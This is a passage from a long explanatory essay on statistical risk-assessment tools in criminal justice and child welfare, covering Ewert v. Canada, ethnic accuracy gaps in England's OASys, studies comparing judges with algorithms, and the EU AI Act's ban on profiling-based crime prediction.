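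Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti name the PSA alongside COMPAS as a tool whose accuracy depends on features such as prior arrests, address and employment. But the PSA doesn't use address or employment. Whether it passes Jorgensen's test depends largely on its use of convictions and missed court dates. A defendant may miss a court date because they decided to run away, which would still be informative in a just world, or because they lacked a car or childcare.

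The reason a defendant missed a court date also affects how a court should respond. When evidence fails the test, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti see its link to injustice as an extra reason to use it to offer support. A defendant who missed court because he had no transport may well miss it again, and the court could act on that prediction by paying his bus fare.

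## Ewert v. Canada and OASys: tools that may be less accurate for minorities

A prisoner can accept that officials may use statistical predictions and still object that nobody has checked whether a tool works for people like him. His complaint is about his own file, but his evidence is a statistic about a group, or the lack of one. Jeffrey Ewert, who identifies as Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, took this kind of complaint to the Supreme Court of Canada and partly won.

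### Ewert's complaint

Ewert is serving two life sentences for a murder and an attempted murder in 1984. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), he challenged five tools that the federal prison service used:

- the Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which psychologists designed to detect psychopathy but also use to assess the risk of reoffending
- the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide and the Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide, which predict violent reoffending
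- the Static-99, which estimates the probability of sexual and violent reoffending
- the Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender, which rates the risk of sexual reoffending and helps staff plan treatment.

The trial judge found that officials had considered results from some of these tools when they set Ewert's security level, refused him escorted absences and decided whether to recommend parole.

Researchers had developed and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people. A tool can do well in such a study and still be useless for a minority, as these invented figures for 1,000 released prisoners show:

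| Share who reoffended | 900 non-Indigenous prisoners | 100 Indigenous prisoners | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 270 of 450 (60%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 290 of 500 (58%) |
| Low score | 90 of 450 (20%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 110 of 500 (22%) |

The score carries no information for the Indigenous prisoners, but the figures for all prisoners combined look almost as good as those for the majority. Ewert later wrote his own account of the litigation, *Cookie-Cutter Corrections*, and its subtitle refers to this mistake as "the fallacy of division", the assumption that what is true of a whole is true of each part.

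At trial, the psychologist Stephen Hart testified for Ewert that such tools are prone to cross-cultural variance, meaning that their accuracy depends on the cultural background of the person assessed. He thought it more likely than not that all five varied to some degree for Indigenous people, but he could not say whether the bias was slight and tolerable or profound. Several kinds of analysis could have settled this, but nobody had completed them for these tools. A 2013 study had suggested that the psychopathy checklist predicted reoffending by Indigenous people, but Hart discounted it, partly because its sample was small.

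The government's expert, the psychologist Marnie Rice, testified that the tools were valid and free of cultural bias. The judge found her evidence of little help and relied on Hart's.

### A duty to check

Canadian law requires the prison service to "take all reasonable steps" to ensure that information it uses about an offender is as accurate as possible. The outcome of the case depended on what Ewert had to prove under that law. The Federal Court of Appeal thought he had to show that the tools were likely to give false results for Indigenous people, which Hart's evidence could not establish. The Supreme Court of Canada disagreed and asked whether the service had taken reasonable steps to avoid relying on inaccurate information. A prisoner can show that it hasn't without proving that any score is wrong.

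It makes sense to put this burden on the service, because a validation study needs the scores and later records of many prisoners, which the service has and a prisoner does not. Under the appeal court's rule, the service could have protected itself by never doing the research.

The service had known of the concern since at least 2000, when Ewert filed his first grievance. It acknowledged open questions about the tools and said it would get an outside opinion, but never did. In 2005 it closed his grievance, saying it was reviewing its assessment tools. Two courts then rejected his legal challenge as premature because of that review, but by the time of the trial there was no evidence that the service had finished it. The service had, however, studied some other tools and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, so it could not credibly argue that such research was impossible.

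The government also argued that the duty covered only record-keeping, so the service merely had to write scores down correctly. Justice Wagner, writing for seven of the nine judges, replied that the law applies to "any information about an offender" that the service uses. The government then argued that a statistical score can't be accurate or inaccurate, only a better or worse predictor. Wagner answered that the service should then make sure it relied on scores that predict well. The government had also defended the tools as more objective than a clinician's impression because scientists can validate them, which Wagner considered another reason to validate them.

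The court also drew on a section of the same statute that requires the service to respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people. Indigenous prisoners were already more likely than others to get high security ratings and served more of their sentences before first release. A tool that overstated their risk could widen these gaps. Wagner wrote that officials must abandon the assumption that all offenders can be treated fairly "by being treated ...". He added that inaccurate tools might understate risk, which would endanger the public.

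Justices Rowe and Côté dissented on this part. They read the duty as covering facts such as age, criminal record and courses completed, and thought a prisoner who objected to how officials reached a decision should challenge that decision in court. On their reading, Ewert could have demanded that officials correct a wrongly copied score, but not that they investigate whether the score was valid.

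The Wisconsin Supreme Court had faced a similar gap in *Loomis*, because nobody had completed a validation study of COMPAS for Wisconsin. It required a warning to judges but let them keep using the scores. The Canadian court required research, which is more demanding and more likely to reveal whether a score is reliable.

### Why the constitutional claims failed

Ewert also relied on two sections of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Section 7 forbids the state from arbitrarily taking away someone's liberty or security. To win under it, he had to show that using the tools on Indigenous prisoners had no rational connection to the aim of predicting reoffending. He needed evidence that the second column of the invented table was true. Hart's evidence that the tools might be somewhat less accurate fell well short, because a poor predictor is still connected to what it predicts.

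Under section 15, which guarantees equality, Ewert argued that the service treated Indigenous prisoners more harshly because it used unreliable information about them and reliable information about others. The trial evidence established a risk that the tools were less accurate for Indigenous people, but not that they overstated Indigenous people's risk or that anyone was treated more harshly as a result. All nine judges rejected both of his Charter claims.

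This outcome is somewhat circular. Ewert lacked evidence of harm largely because the service hadn't done the research, which was the failure he was complaining about. He could succeed under the statute without that evidence, but not under the Charter.

The court declared that the service had breached its duty. If the service wanted to keep using the tools, it had to at least study whether and how far they varied across cultures, and depending on the results it might have to modify them or stop using them for Indigenous prisoners. But the declaration set no deadline and did not overturn any decision about Ewert. The court also declined to restore an earlier order that had barred the service from using his scores. He would have to start new proceedings to get any further remedy.

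### What OASys scores

In England and Wales, the government has more than once done the kind of research that the Canadian court demanded. The Offender Assessment System (OASys) has been in use since 2001. Statewatch's *UK: Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* (2025) reports figures that the civil liberties organisation obtained under freedom of information law. Staff completed 9,420 assessments in one week of January 2025, or more than 1,300 a day, and the database held over seven million scores. One assessment can produce several scores, so the seven million is not a count of people.

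An assessment usually begins with a prison or probation officer recording information about the offence and matters such as housing, work, relationships, drugs, alcohol and attitudes. Formulas then turn some of this information into percentages. The simplest, OGRS3, uses only sex, age, offence type and criminal record to estimate the chance of proven reoffending within one or two years. OVP1, which predicts violence, adds answers from the officer's assessment, such as ratings of temper control. A third tool, RSR, predicts serious violent and sexual offences.

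According to Statewatch, the scores inform decisions on bail, sentencing, the type of prison and access to education and rehabilitation programmes. They also help determine how closely probation officers supervise someone.

The main formulas in OASys are fixed, so Statewatch's description of OASys as machine learning that adapts as it takes in data is misleading about them. *Revalidation* (Craik, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Ministry of Justice, lists OGRS3 as built from data on people sentenced or released in early 2002 and OVP1 from cases between 2002 and 2004. Both were still in use in 2024. Like the Illinois parole tables, they are more likely to become inaccurate because they are not updated than because they change.

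### The ministry's figures by ethnicity

The government's compendium *Research and analysis on the Offender Assessment System* covers studies completed between 2009 and 2013. In one of them, NOMS, the agency that then ran prisons and probation, followed 92,514 cases for two years. It measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scored higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

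For non-violent reoffending, the tool's AUC was 0.797 for white offenders, 0.767 for Asian offenders, 0.744 for offenders of mixed ethnicity and 0.741 for Black offenders. So if each group had 1,000 pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not, the tool would put about 56 more Black pairs than white pairs in the wrong order.

Part of such a gap can arise even when a tool treats everyone alike. An AUC is lower when the people in a group have similar risks, because they are harder to tell apart. Hedden's coin predictor, for example, has an AUC of 0.80 in room A and 0.60 in room B. NOMS therefore recalculated the figures as though each group had the same spread of scores. This removed nearly all of the difference between women and men, but not between ethnic groups, and the agency called the remaining shortfall for minority groups its greatest concern. It also considered separate formulas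 for different groups but concluded that they would not improve predictions enough to be worth introducing.

The same study compared predicted rates with actual ones. The actual rate of non-violent offending was 2.6 percentage points below the prediction for White offenders, but 2.2 points above it for Black offenders and 3.4 points above it for Asian offenders. Statewatch cites the study's finding that overall reoffending was lower than predicted, and infers that the system tends to produce scores that are too high. For non-violent offences by Black and Asian people, however, the predictions were too low. These figures include only offences that led to a caution or conviction, so heavier policing of a group could make a tool appear to understate that group's risk.

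Craik and colleagues repeated the checks on people who began community supervision in the second half of 2018. They used Harrell's C-index, which one can read like an AUC but which allows for people who leave the study early, for example because they go back to prison. The technical appendix to the Ministry of Justice's *Revalidation* (2024) gives these results for people with a full OASys assessment:

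| | White | Black | Mixed | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending (OGRS3): C-index | 0.711 | 0.683 | 0.693 | 0.708 |
| Any reoffending: actual minus predicted rate, in points | −1.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Violence (OVP1): C-index | 0.707 | 0.676 | 0.689 | 0.729 |
| Violence: actual minus predicted rate, in points | −0.1 | −1.8 | 0.0 | −1.1 |

The violence tool ranked Black people less accurately than white people by 0.031, the same gap NOMS had found for the tool more than a decade earlier. It also overstated Black people's risk, predicting that about 37 per cent would commit a violent offence when 35 per cent did. Craik and colleagues treat a difference of that size as negligible, but it might still matter for an individual near a threshold.

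For the most serious non-sexual violence, the error was in the opposite direction. The RSR component predicted a rate of about 2.1 per cent for both Black and white people, but the actual rates were 3.6 per cent for Black people and 2.1 per cent for white people. This error was slightly smaller in percentage points than the one for violence in general, but much larger relative to the predicted rate. Because the tools overstated Black people's risk of violence in general and understated their risk of serious violence, neither "biased against Black people" nor "biased in their favour" describes OASys as a whole.

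These studies also show how hard it is to validate a tool for a small group. The tool for contact sexual offences had a C-index of 0.356 among men of mixed ethnicity, which is worse than guessing, but there were only 153 such men, and three of them reoffended. Canada's prison service would face the same difficulty with tools that predict rare crimes among Indigenous prisoners, though pooling records over many years would help.

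### False entries

Several prisoners also told Statewatch that their files were wrong. Some Black and other minority prisoners said assessors had labelled them gang members without evidence. Others found that their reports listed the wrong offence, listed too many offences or included facts about a co-defendant. One man who challenged an increase in his risk score said staff then accused him of "offence paralleling behaviour", meaning conduct in prison that resembles the original crime. Statewatch also quotes a man serving a life sentence who told a University of Birmingham researcher that his record was like a snowball, picking up more inaccurate entries with every turn.

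Sobanan Narenthiran, a former prisoner who now helps run a social enterprise, said that people often don't know what officers have written about them, and that staff tend to dismiss objections unless a lawyer is involved. He also said that fellow prisoners had warned him not to speak openly to assessors, because what he said could count against him.

These accounts come from a few people and don't show how common such errors are, but officials' own evidence makes them plausible. In a survey of 1,093 assessors for NOMS, three quarters thought the quality of assessments could be improved, and 40 per cent rated those from other prisons or probation areas as only fair or poor. Some managers told the researchers that staff cut and pasted information from one section to another, which can easily spread mistakes.

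A prisoner who wants to dispute an entry can start with the officer responsible for his case. The Prison Reform Trust's information sheet *Offender Management and Sentence Planning* (2018, updated February 2026) tells prisoners to ask their key worker or apply for a meeting, and suggests an internal complaint if they have trouble getting a response.

### Why mending one fault leaves the others

Prisoners in both countries complained about three distinct faults. A tool may rank people in one group less accurately, overstate or understate the whole group's risk, or rely on a false record about one person.

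OGRS3's average prediction for Black people was almost exactly right, but it was worse at identifying which of them would reoffend. The tool for serious violence had the opposite problem among people of mixed ethnicity. Its C-index was 0.751, the same as for everyone, but it predicted a rate of 2.4 per cent when the actual rate was 4.0. That group had only 1,553 people, so both figures are rough.

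On paper, the ministry could easily correct the average error by subtracting 1.8 points from every Black person's violence score. But the ranking within the group would not change, and the C-index depends only on that ranking, so it would stay at 0.676. To rank people better, the ministry would need more informative questions or different weights. The subtraction would also give people with identical records different scores because of their race, which is the objection to race-specific thresholds in Broward County.

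Neither repair would help someone with a false record. Suppose an officer copies a co-defendant's robbery into a man's file, and his score rises from 25 to 40 per cent. If 1,000 people have a score of 40 per cent and 400 of them reoffend, the tool is calibrated at that score. Removing him would change the reoffending rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so no validation study would detect the error. Correcting his file would give him the right score without changing the formula for anyone else.

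If assessors often put false information in Black prisoners' files, the tool will probably rank Black prisoners less accurately. A false gang label can also harm a prisoner without affecting any risk score, because parole boards and prison staff may read the report.

The kind of fault determines what a person can reasonably ask for. Someone whose record is false can demand a correction. Someone whose group the tool overrates can argue that his score is probably too high, although, as in Hu's example of Emily, a narrower group might suggest otherwise. If the tool is poor at ranking people within his group, he can't say whether his own score is too high or too low, but he can ask officials to give it less weight and look harder at other evidence about him. The trial judge in Ewert's case reached a similar conclusion, finding that officials should not rely on the scores by themselves.

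### The replacement for OASys

The Ministry of Justice told Statewatch that it was developing a new digital tool to replace OASys, in a project called Assess Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS). It had been piloting an early prototype since December 2024 and aimed for a national rollout in 2026. In October 2025 the minister Jake Richards gave a more cautious answer to a parliamentary question, published in Parallel Parliament's *Administration of Justice* (2025). He said that a small group of staff in four probation regions was testing the tool, and that "elements" of it would roll out nationally from March 2026.

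In August 2026 the ministry was still paying for parts of it to be built. A contract notice from that month, reproduced in D3 Tenders' *Assess Risk, Needs & Strengths (ARNS) Project* (2026), describes ARNS as a service that "will replace OASys". Stotles' *Assess Risk, Needs & Strengths (ARNS) Project* lists Hippo Digital as the supplier and the contract's value as about £19.1 million.

New software could make it easier to spot and correct false entries, particularly if prisoners can see what staff have written. It will not make the predictions more accurate unless the ministry also changes the formulas. The ministry's analysts had a newer violence formula, OVP2, by 2009, but the ministry had still not adopted it by 2024. Craik and colleagues attribute the delay in introducing the newer tools to pressure on resources. On the 2018 data, OVP2 would have cut the overstatement of Black people's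 risk from 1.8 points to 0.3, but the gap in ranking accuracy between white and Black people would have shrunk only from 0.031 to 0.026.

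## Judges with and without risk scores: Kentucky, Virginia and Dane County

When defendants object to risk scores, courts often answer that a judge makes the final decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court relied on this in *Loomis*, where it barred judges from letting a score determine a sentence. This reasoning depends on judges using what they learn from the file and the defendant to consider relevant facts that a formula leaves out. But prejudice or a bad mood can also affect a judge's decision. Researchers have tried to find out which happens by comparing people's predictions with those made by tools, and by tracking what judges did once they had scores.

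### Outcomes nobody sees

Comparing a judge with a tool is hard because nobody finds out whether a defendant jailed before trial would have come back to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose judges jail defendants who seem agitated at the hearing, and agitated defendants really are riskier. A researcher who has only the files might assume that the jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, and so wrongly conclude that a tool could have released them safely.

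Kleinberg, Mullainathan and three colleagues worked on a way around this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). They used about 758,000 New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 in which a judge had decided whether to release the defendant. Defendants got a strict or a lenient judge more or less by chance. Suppose the lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and the strict ones release 80. An algorithm can pick the 10 it rates riskiest among the lenient judges' 90 to jail as well. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are known, so the researchers can compare them with the outcomes of the strict judges' 80.

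In the main simulation, using the algorithm to decide whom to jail would have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 per cent, with the same number of people jailed as under the judges. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in missed dates. It could have reduced racial disparities in jail at the same time.

The team then trained a second model to predict judges' decisions from the file. Following that model's predictions would have led to better results than the judges' actual decisions. So whatever else influenced the judges, such as a defendant's manner or the judge's mood, seems on balance to have made their decisions worse.

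The simulation's main limit is that nobody has tried this policy in practice. It assumes that judges would follow the algorithm and that they mostly want to prevent missed court dates, which is the risk New York law told them to consider. If a judge knowingly accepts the risk of releasing a mother because her children need her, and she misses court, the release looks like a mistake in such a study. The simulation also doesn't compare an algorithm with unaided judgment, because judges already had a release recommendation for each defendant from the New York City Criminal Justice Agency, based on a points checklist.

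Even with these recommendations, judges in New York treated Black and white defendants unequally. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (2022), Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used the same kind of chance assignment to estimate the average risk of each group, including defendants whom judges had jailed. They concluded that about two thirds of the gap in release rates remained when they compared defendants who posed the same risk.

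### Lay people against COMPAS

Dressel and Farid's 2018 study, which Jorgensen cites for its simple two-factor model, also tested how well people predict rearrest. They recruited 400 participants online and showed each one short descriptions of 50 defendants, drawn from a set of 1,000 in ProPublica's Broward County data. A description gave the defendant's age, sex, current charge and criminal record, but not race. Participants guessed whether each defendant would be rearrested within two years and learned after each guess whether they were right.

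When Dressel and Farid pooled the guesses by majority vote, the participants were right about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. They also reproduced most of its racial gap in false positives. Their rates were 37 per cent for Black defendants and 27 per cent for white defendants, compared with 40 and 25 for COMPAS on the same defendants. The gap persisted without the tool because the participants were reading records that differed by race.

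Lin, Jung and colleagues replied in *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism* (2020). They repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result, then varied the conditions. Algorithms did better than people on the three other datasets in the study, especially when participants got no feedback. Algorithms also did better when the descriptions included more risk factors.

On arrests for violence in Broward, COMPAS was right about 89 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for people without feedback. But only about 11 per cent of those defendants had a new arrest for violence, so anyone who guessed "no" every time would also have been right about 89 per cent of the time. The people without feedback were wrong mostly because they predicted violence far too often.

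That mistake matters for courts because judges get little feedback. A judge will probably hear about it if a man she released attacks someone, but she can't learn that a man she jailed would have been harmless. Neither experiment tested judges, though. The participants had only written descriptions and couldn't ask questions or hear a defence lawyer, so these studies can't measure what a hearing adds.

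### Kentucky's mandatory scores

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976, according to the Minneapolis Fed. A law that took effect in June 2011 made judges consider the scores and recommended that they not set money bail for people at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) compares decisions before and after the law, using records of more than a million criminal cases.

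Judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly. The release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by four percentage points, according to Stevenson and Doleac (2018). It would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had followed every recommendation. Missed court dates and new crimes before trial also increased. Judges gradually returned to their old habits, and The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial effect had disappeared by the start of 2016. Nobody checked how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

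Stevenson found no effect on racial gaps in detention after accounting for different trends across the state's regions. The study's main weakness is that the 2011 law also changed other parts of criminal justice, including drug penalties, so a before-and-after comparison can't perfectly isolate the scores' effect.

The economist Alex Albright studied the effect of the recommendations by comparing cases on either side of the score below which they applied, before and after June 2011. A recommendation of leniency made judges about 50 per cent more likely to be lenient, even though they could have seen the same score without it. Albright suggests that recommendations protect judges from blame, because if a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that she followed the state's advice.

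Judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. This is compatible with Stevenson's result, since Stevenson measured who stayed in jail across the state, while Albright measured how judges set bail for people with equal scores.

The disparity in overrides is evidence of bias, but not proof. A judge knows things that the score leaves out, such as the details of the alleged crime, and some of these may differ by race. If that were the whole explanation, we would expect worse outcomes to justify the extra caution, but outcomes are missing for the people who stayed in jail. A Black defendant in Kentucky might therefore have had a fairer chance with a judge who followed the recommendation mechanically, even if the score reflected unequal policing.

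### Youth and sentencing in Virginia

Virginia began using risk scores in sentencing statewide in 2002, mainly to identify people convicted of nonviolent felonies whom judges could safely keep out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) evaluated the change. The study covered tens of thousands of felony convictions from 2000 to 2004, according to The Washington Informer.

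Stevenson and Doleac reported in the 2019 version of the paper that the scores influenced judges, leading to longer sentences for people with higher scores and shorter ones for people with lower scores. But they found no detectable improvement in public safety and no overall fall in imprisonment, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

Part of the reason was that judges in Virginia went easier on young defendants than the risk scores implied. Youth raises a score because young people reoffend more often, but judges have long treated it as a reason for a lighter sentence because they consider young people less culpable. Despite this leniency, The Washington Informer reports that defendants under 23 became four percentage points more likely to be locked up after the reform, and that their sentences became 12 per cent longer, relative to older defendants. It also reports that Black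 defendants faced longer sentences.

A judge can know that a 20-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think he deserves less punishment, so it would be a mistake to count this leniency as bad prediction. Stevenson and Doleac point out that earlier studies may have exaggerated judges' errors by assuming that judges care only about risk. This objection partly applies to the New York simulation.

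But a judge who gives every 20-year-old a shorter sentence is also relying on a generalization about 20-year-olds rather than judging each one individually. The score uses the same generalization, and only the conclusion she draws from it is different. To treat one of them as an individual, she would have to ask how mature he was and what part he played in the crime.

The study's main limit is that it covers a short period in one state where judges were free to ignore the scores, so it can't establish what a better tool or a stricter rule would have achieved. Following the recommendations strictly would have been harsh on young defendants.

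### The Dane County trial

The best evidence about judges comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers ran a randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment. The tool's nine factors are:

- age at the current arrest
- whether the current charge is for a violent offence
- whether another charge was pending
- previous misdemeanour convictions
- previous felony convictions
- previous convictions for violence
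- missed court dates in the past two years
- older missed court dates
- any previous sentence to jail or prison.

Each outcome has its own point system. For the new-arrest score, a 22-year-old with a pending charge and no other record gets two points for his age and three for the charge. Those five points, out of a possible 13, convert to a 4 on a six-point scale. The county's grid then combines the scores with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a written promise to return.

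In the experiment described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), a clerk numbered the cases in order as they came in. The judge got the scores and the recommendation in even-numbered cases and neither in odd-numbered ones. In every case the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family and time in the area, which the tool ignores. If individual judgment improves on a score, it should be by using information of this kind.

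The early data covered the first 1,891 cases. Here is how the judge's decisions compared with the recommendations, which the researchers calculated for everyone:

| | Judge did not see the score | Judge saw the score |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the recommendation | 659 (70%) | 716 (76%) |
| More lenient | 195 (21%) | 162 (17%) |
| Harsher | 89 (9%) | 70 (7%) |
| Total | 943 | 948 |

The scores brought the judge's decisions slightly closer to the recommendations, but the judge still disagreed with the recommendations in about a quarter of cases. Some decisions became stricter and others more lenient, so the share of defendants who had to pay cash bail stayed at about 25 per cent. Imai and colleagues found little effect on racial differences, but some signs that the scores made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men.

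*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses the same data to examine whether the decisions got better. It defines good decisions as those that give cash bail only to people who would otherwise commit a new crime or miss court. Nobody knows how the people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. But because cases were randomly assigned, both halves of the trial should contain about the same share of people who would commit a new crime on a signature bond. So if the judge gives signature bonds to fewer of these people in one half, she must have correctly set cash bail for more of them. The same reasoning applies to people who would not commit a new crime.

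In the published counts, 22.4 per cent of defendants got a signature bond and committed a new crime when the judge did not have the scores, compared with 21.3 per cent when the judge did. The share who got a signature bond and committed no new crime was 52.4 per cent without the scores and 53.1 per cent with them. A rough calculation from these figures puts the judge's error rate a little under two percentage points lower with the scores, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The fuller analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement.

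They then asked what would have happened if the county had followed every recommendation. No one in the trial got a decision that way, so they could only calculate a best and a worst case. Even so, the recommendations would clearly have imposed cash bail on more people who didn't need it, particularly among non-white defendants. They concluded that the judge's own decisions were preferable if needless bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond for someone who then commits a new crime. At lower ratios the data were inconclusive. For violent crime, which is much rarer, the threshold is only 0.35 in the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues.

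This is the strongest result in favour of judges, but it isn't directly comparable with the New York simulation, which it appears to contradict. In New York, the algorithm had to jail the same number of people as the judges. In Dane County, the recommendation was cash bail in 36 per cent of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25 per cent. Some of the extra mistakes therefore come from where the county set its thresholds, and a more lenient grid using the same scores might have done better. The trial doesn't establish that the judge was better at telling dangerous people from harmless ones.

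Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the tool's inputs to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, which was harsher than the judge too. This is weak evidence about today's much more capable models, and the comparison doesn't show what any model would do with the police account and the lawyers' arguments.

Those data covered only about 40 per cent of the cases in the trial. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the final results, which are similar. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, 45 per cent got a signature bond when the scores were available and 58 per cent did when they weren't. Yet new crimes, missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't differ significantly. New crimes occurred in 28 per cent of cases with the scores and 27 per cent of cases without them.

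Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The tool may not have predicted well in Dane County, since people with high risk scores for missing court did so only modestly more often than people with low scores. Bail may also do little to change behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. If that is right, neither a wiser judge nor a better tool could prevent much crime through bail decisions, but either could still spare people from paying for their release or staying in jail because they can't pay.

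One county's results may not hold elsewhere. Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, released more defendants after it adopted the same tool along with other reforms, with no increase in missed court dates or new charges, according to MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment*. The other reforms may explain much of this result. Dyevre (2026) reviews the research in *Man and Machine* and concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

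### Why child welfare workers set scores aside

Court records contain decisions but rarely the reasoning behind them. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 recorded meetings in which teams of officials in Douglas County, Colorado, decided which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The meetings covered 207 reports. The county randomly gave some teams a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would be removed from home within two years.

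Workers discussed a report before looking at the score. They found mid-range scores useless. They accepted scores that agreed with their view, and the researchers never heard anyone criticize such a score. But they looked for flaws in scores that disagreed, which they thought lacked context and gave too much weight to a family's history or to particular risk factors. A high score changed their decision in only two cases.

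Some of these complaints were well founded. The score used 460 pieces of information from old records but nothing from the new report, so it couldn't take account of an injury that a teacher had just described or a counsellor who was already helping the family. But workers sometimes misunderstood the tool. Some assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised a score, but the model didn't use criminal records, so discounting a score for that reason would be a mistake.

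The one-sided scrutiny is a more general problem. Workers who look for missing context only when a score contradicts them will keep the context that supports their first impression and miss the context that would undermine it. The study didn't follow the children, so it can't show how often the workers were right, and it covers one county soon after the tool was introduced.

Other officials have made better use of scores. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) evaluated a randomized trial of 4,752 child-welfare referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors kept their discretion, and those who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and arranged more services for them, but changed little for other children. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence of wider racial disparities.

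### When an override deserves trust

Discretion is most likely to help when an official knows a specific fact that is relevant to the outcome and that the tool doesn't count. A defendant who missed court last year because he was in hospital gets the same points as one who ran away, and a judge who has seen the hospital record is right to treat him differently. An override deserves less trust when the official can't name such a fact, or when the score already includes it. It deserves the least trust when officials accept an excuse from one group that they reject from another.

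If judges recorded why they overrode a tool's recommendation, courts could check whether those reasons added information that the score lacked. Suppose judges release 100 people against the tool's recommendation because a drug counsellor vouches for them, and another 100 with similar scores for no stated reason. If 15 of the first group and 30 of the second commit a new crime, the counsellor's support probably added such information. A court could also compare override rates by race among people with the same score, as Albright did, and see whether the recorded reasons explain any difference.

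Harsh overrides are harder to check, because no one can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. That is a reason to demand more from a judge who overrides a tool to detain someone. Unexplained discretion can violate due process. Garrett and Monahan's *Judging Risk* (2020) describes Harris County, Texas, where judges rejected as many as 66 per cent of the county pretrial staff's release recommendations. A federal appeals court upheld a ruling against the county's bail system, in which individual judges' decisions were arbitrary in practice.

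In national guidelines published in 2022 with support from the US Justice Department, the Council of State Governments Justice Center asked agencies to test post-conviction risk tools on their own populations. Human overrides need the same local testing, because if judges depart from a county's tool in a quarter of cases, validating the tool tests only part of the county's procedure.

Judges sometimes depart from a score because of what they think a defendant deserves, as with young defendants in Virginia, and no accuracy test can show whether they are right. But a state that wants courts to treat youth as a reason for mercy could write that into its sentencing rules, so that a 20-year-old's sentence would depend less on which judge he got.

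## The European ban on predicting crime from profiles, and pattern-based stops in the United States

In *Loomis* and *Ewert*, the courts let officials keep using risk scores, subject to warnings in Wisconsin and research in Canada. By contrast, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act bans marketing, putting into service or using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime, if the prediction is based "solely" on profiling that person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. It exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

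The Act gives its reasons in numbered recitals. According to the European Commission's *Recital 42* page, people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour". The recital ties this to the presumption of innocence and lists characteristics that aren't enough by themselves to judge someone, including nationality, place of residence, number of children, level of debt and type of car. The recital calls for individualized evidence and doesn't address error rates.

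In EU law, profiling covers any automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, including their behaviour, location or movements. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, add that applying a profile built from other people's crimes to an individual counts as profiling that individual. Actuarial inference works this way, so COMPAS profiles everyone it scores. The legality of a similar tool in Europe therefore depends on whether it bases its predictions "solely" on profiling.

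### What "solely" lets through

Under the guidelines, police may not use a system that predicts terrorism solely from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status. A tool that rates children as likely offenders because a sibling or friend has a high score is also likely to be illegal.

But a judge may use a risk tool when deciding whether to jail someone before trial for an alleged serious crime. In the Commission's example, the tool is trained on data about criminal history, age group, social behaviour, income and employment. The Commission thinks this use is allowed because the tool helps a judge assess whether there are valid grounds for detention.

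This example is hard to reconcile with the recital. Suppose two men face the same robbery charge on equally strong evidence. The tool estimates a 30 per cent chance of reoffending for one, a 45-year-old with a job, and 60 per cent for the other, an unemployed 20-year-old. The evidence of robbery is a verifiable fact, but it is the same for both men, so their scores differ only because of their profiles. If the judge jails only the younger man, the reason is his age and unemployment. The Commission's reading therefore allows a profile to determine who goes to jail, as long as there is first some concrete fact about a crime.

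A developer might also try to avoid the ban by adding one relevant fact to a list of personal characteristics. To prevent this, the guidelines require any additional elements to be "real, substantial and meaningful", which authorities must judge case by case. Wisconsin's rule against determinative scores raises a similar problem, since it is hard to say how much the other evidence must influence the decision.

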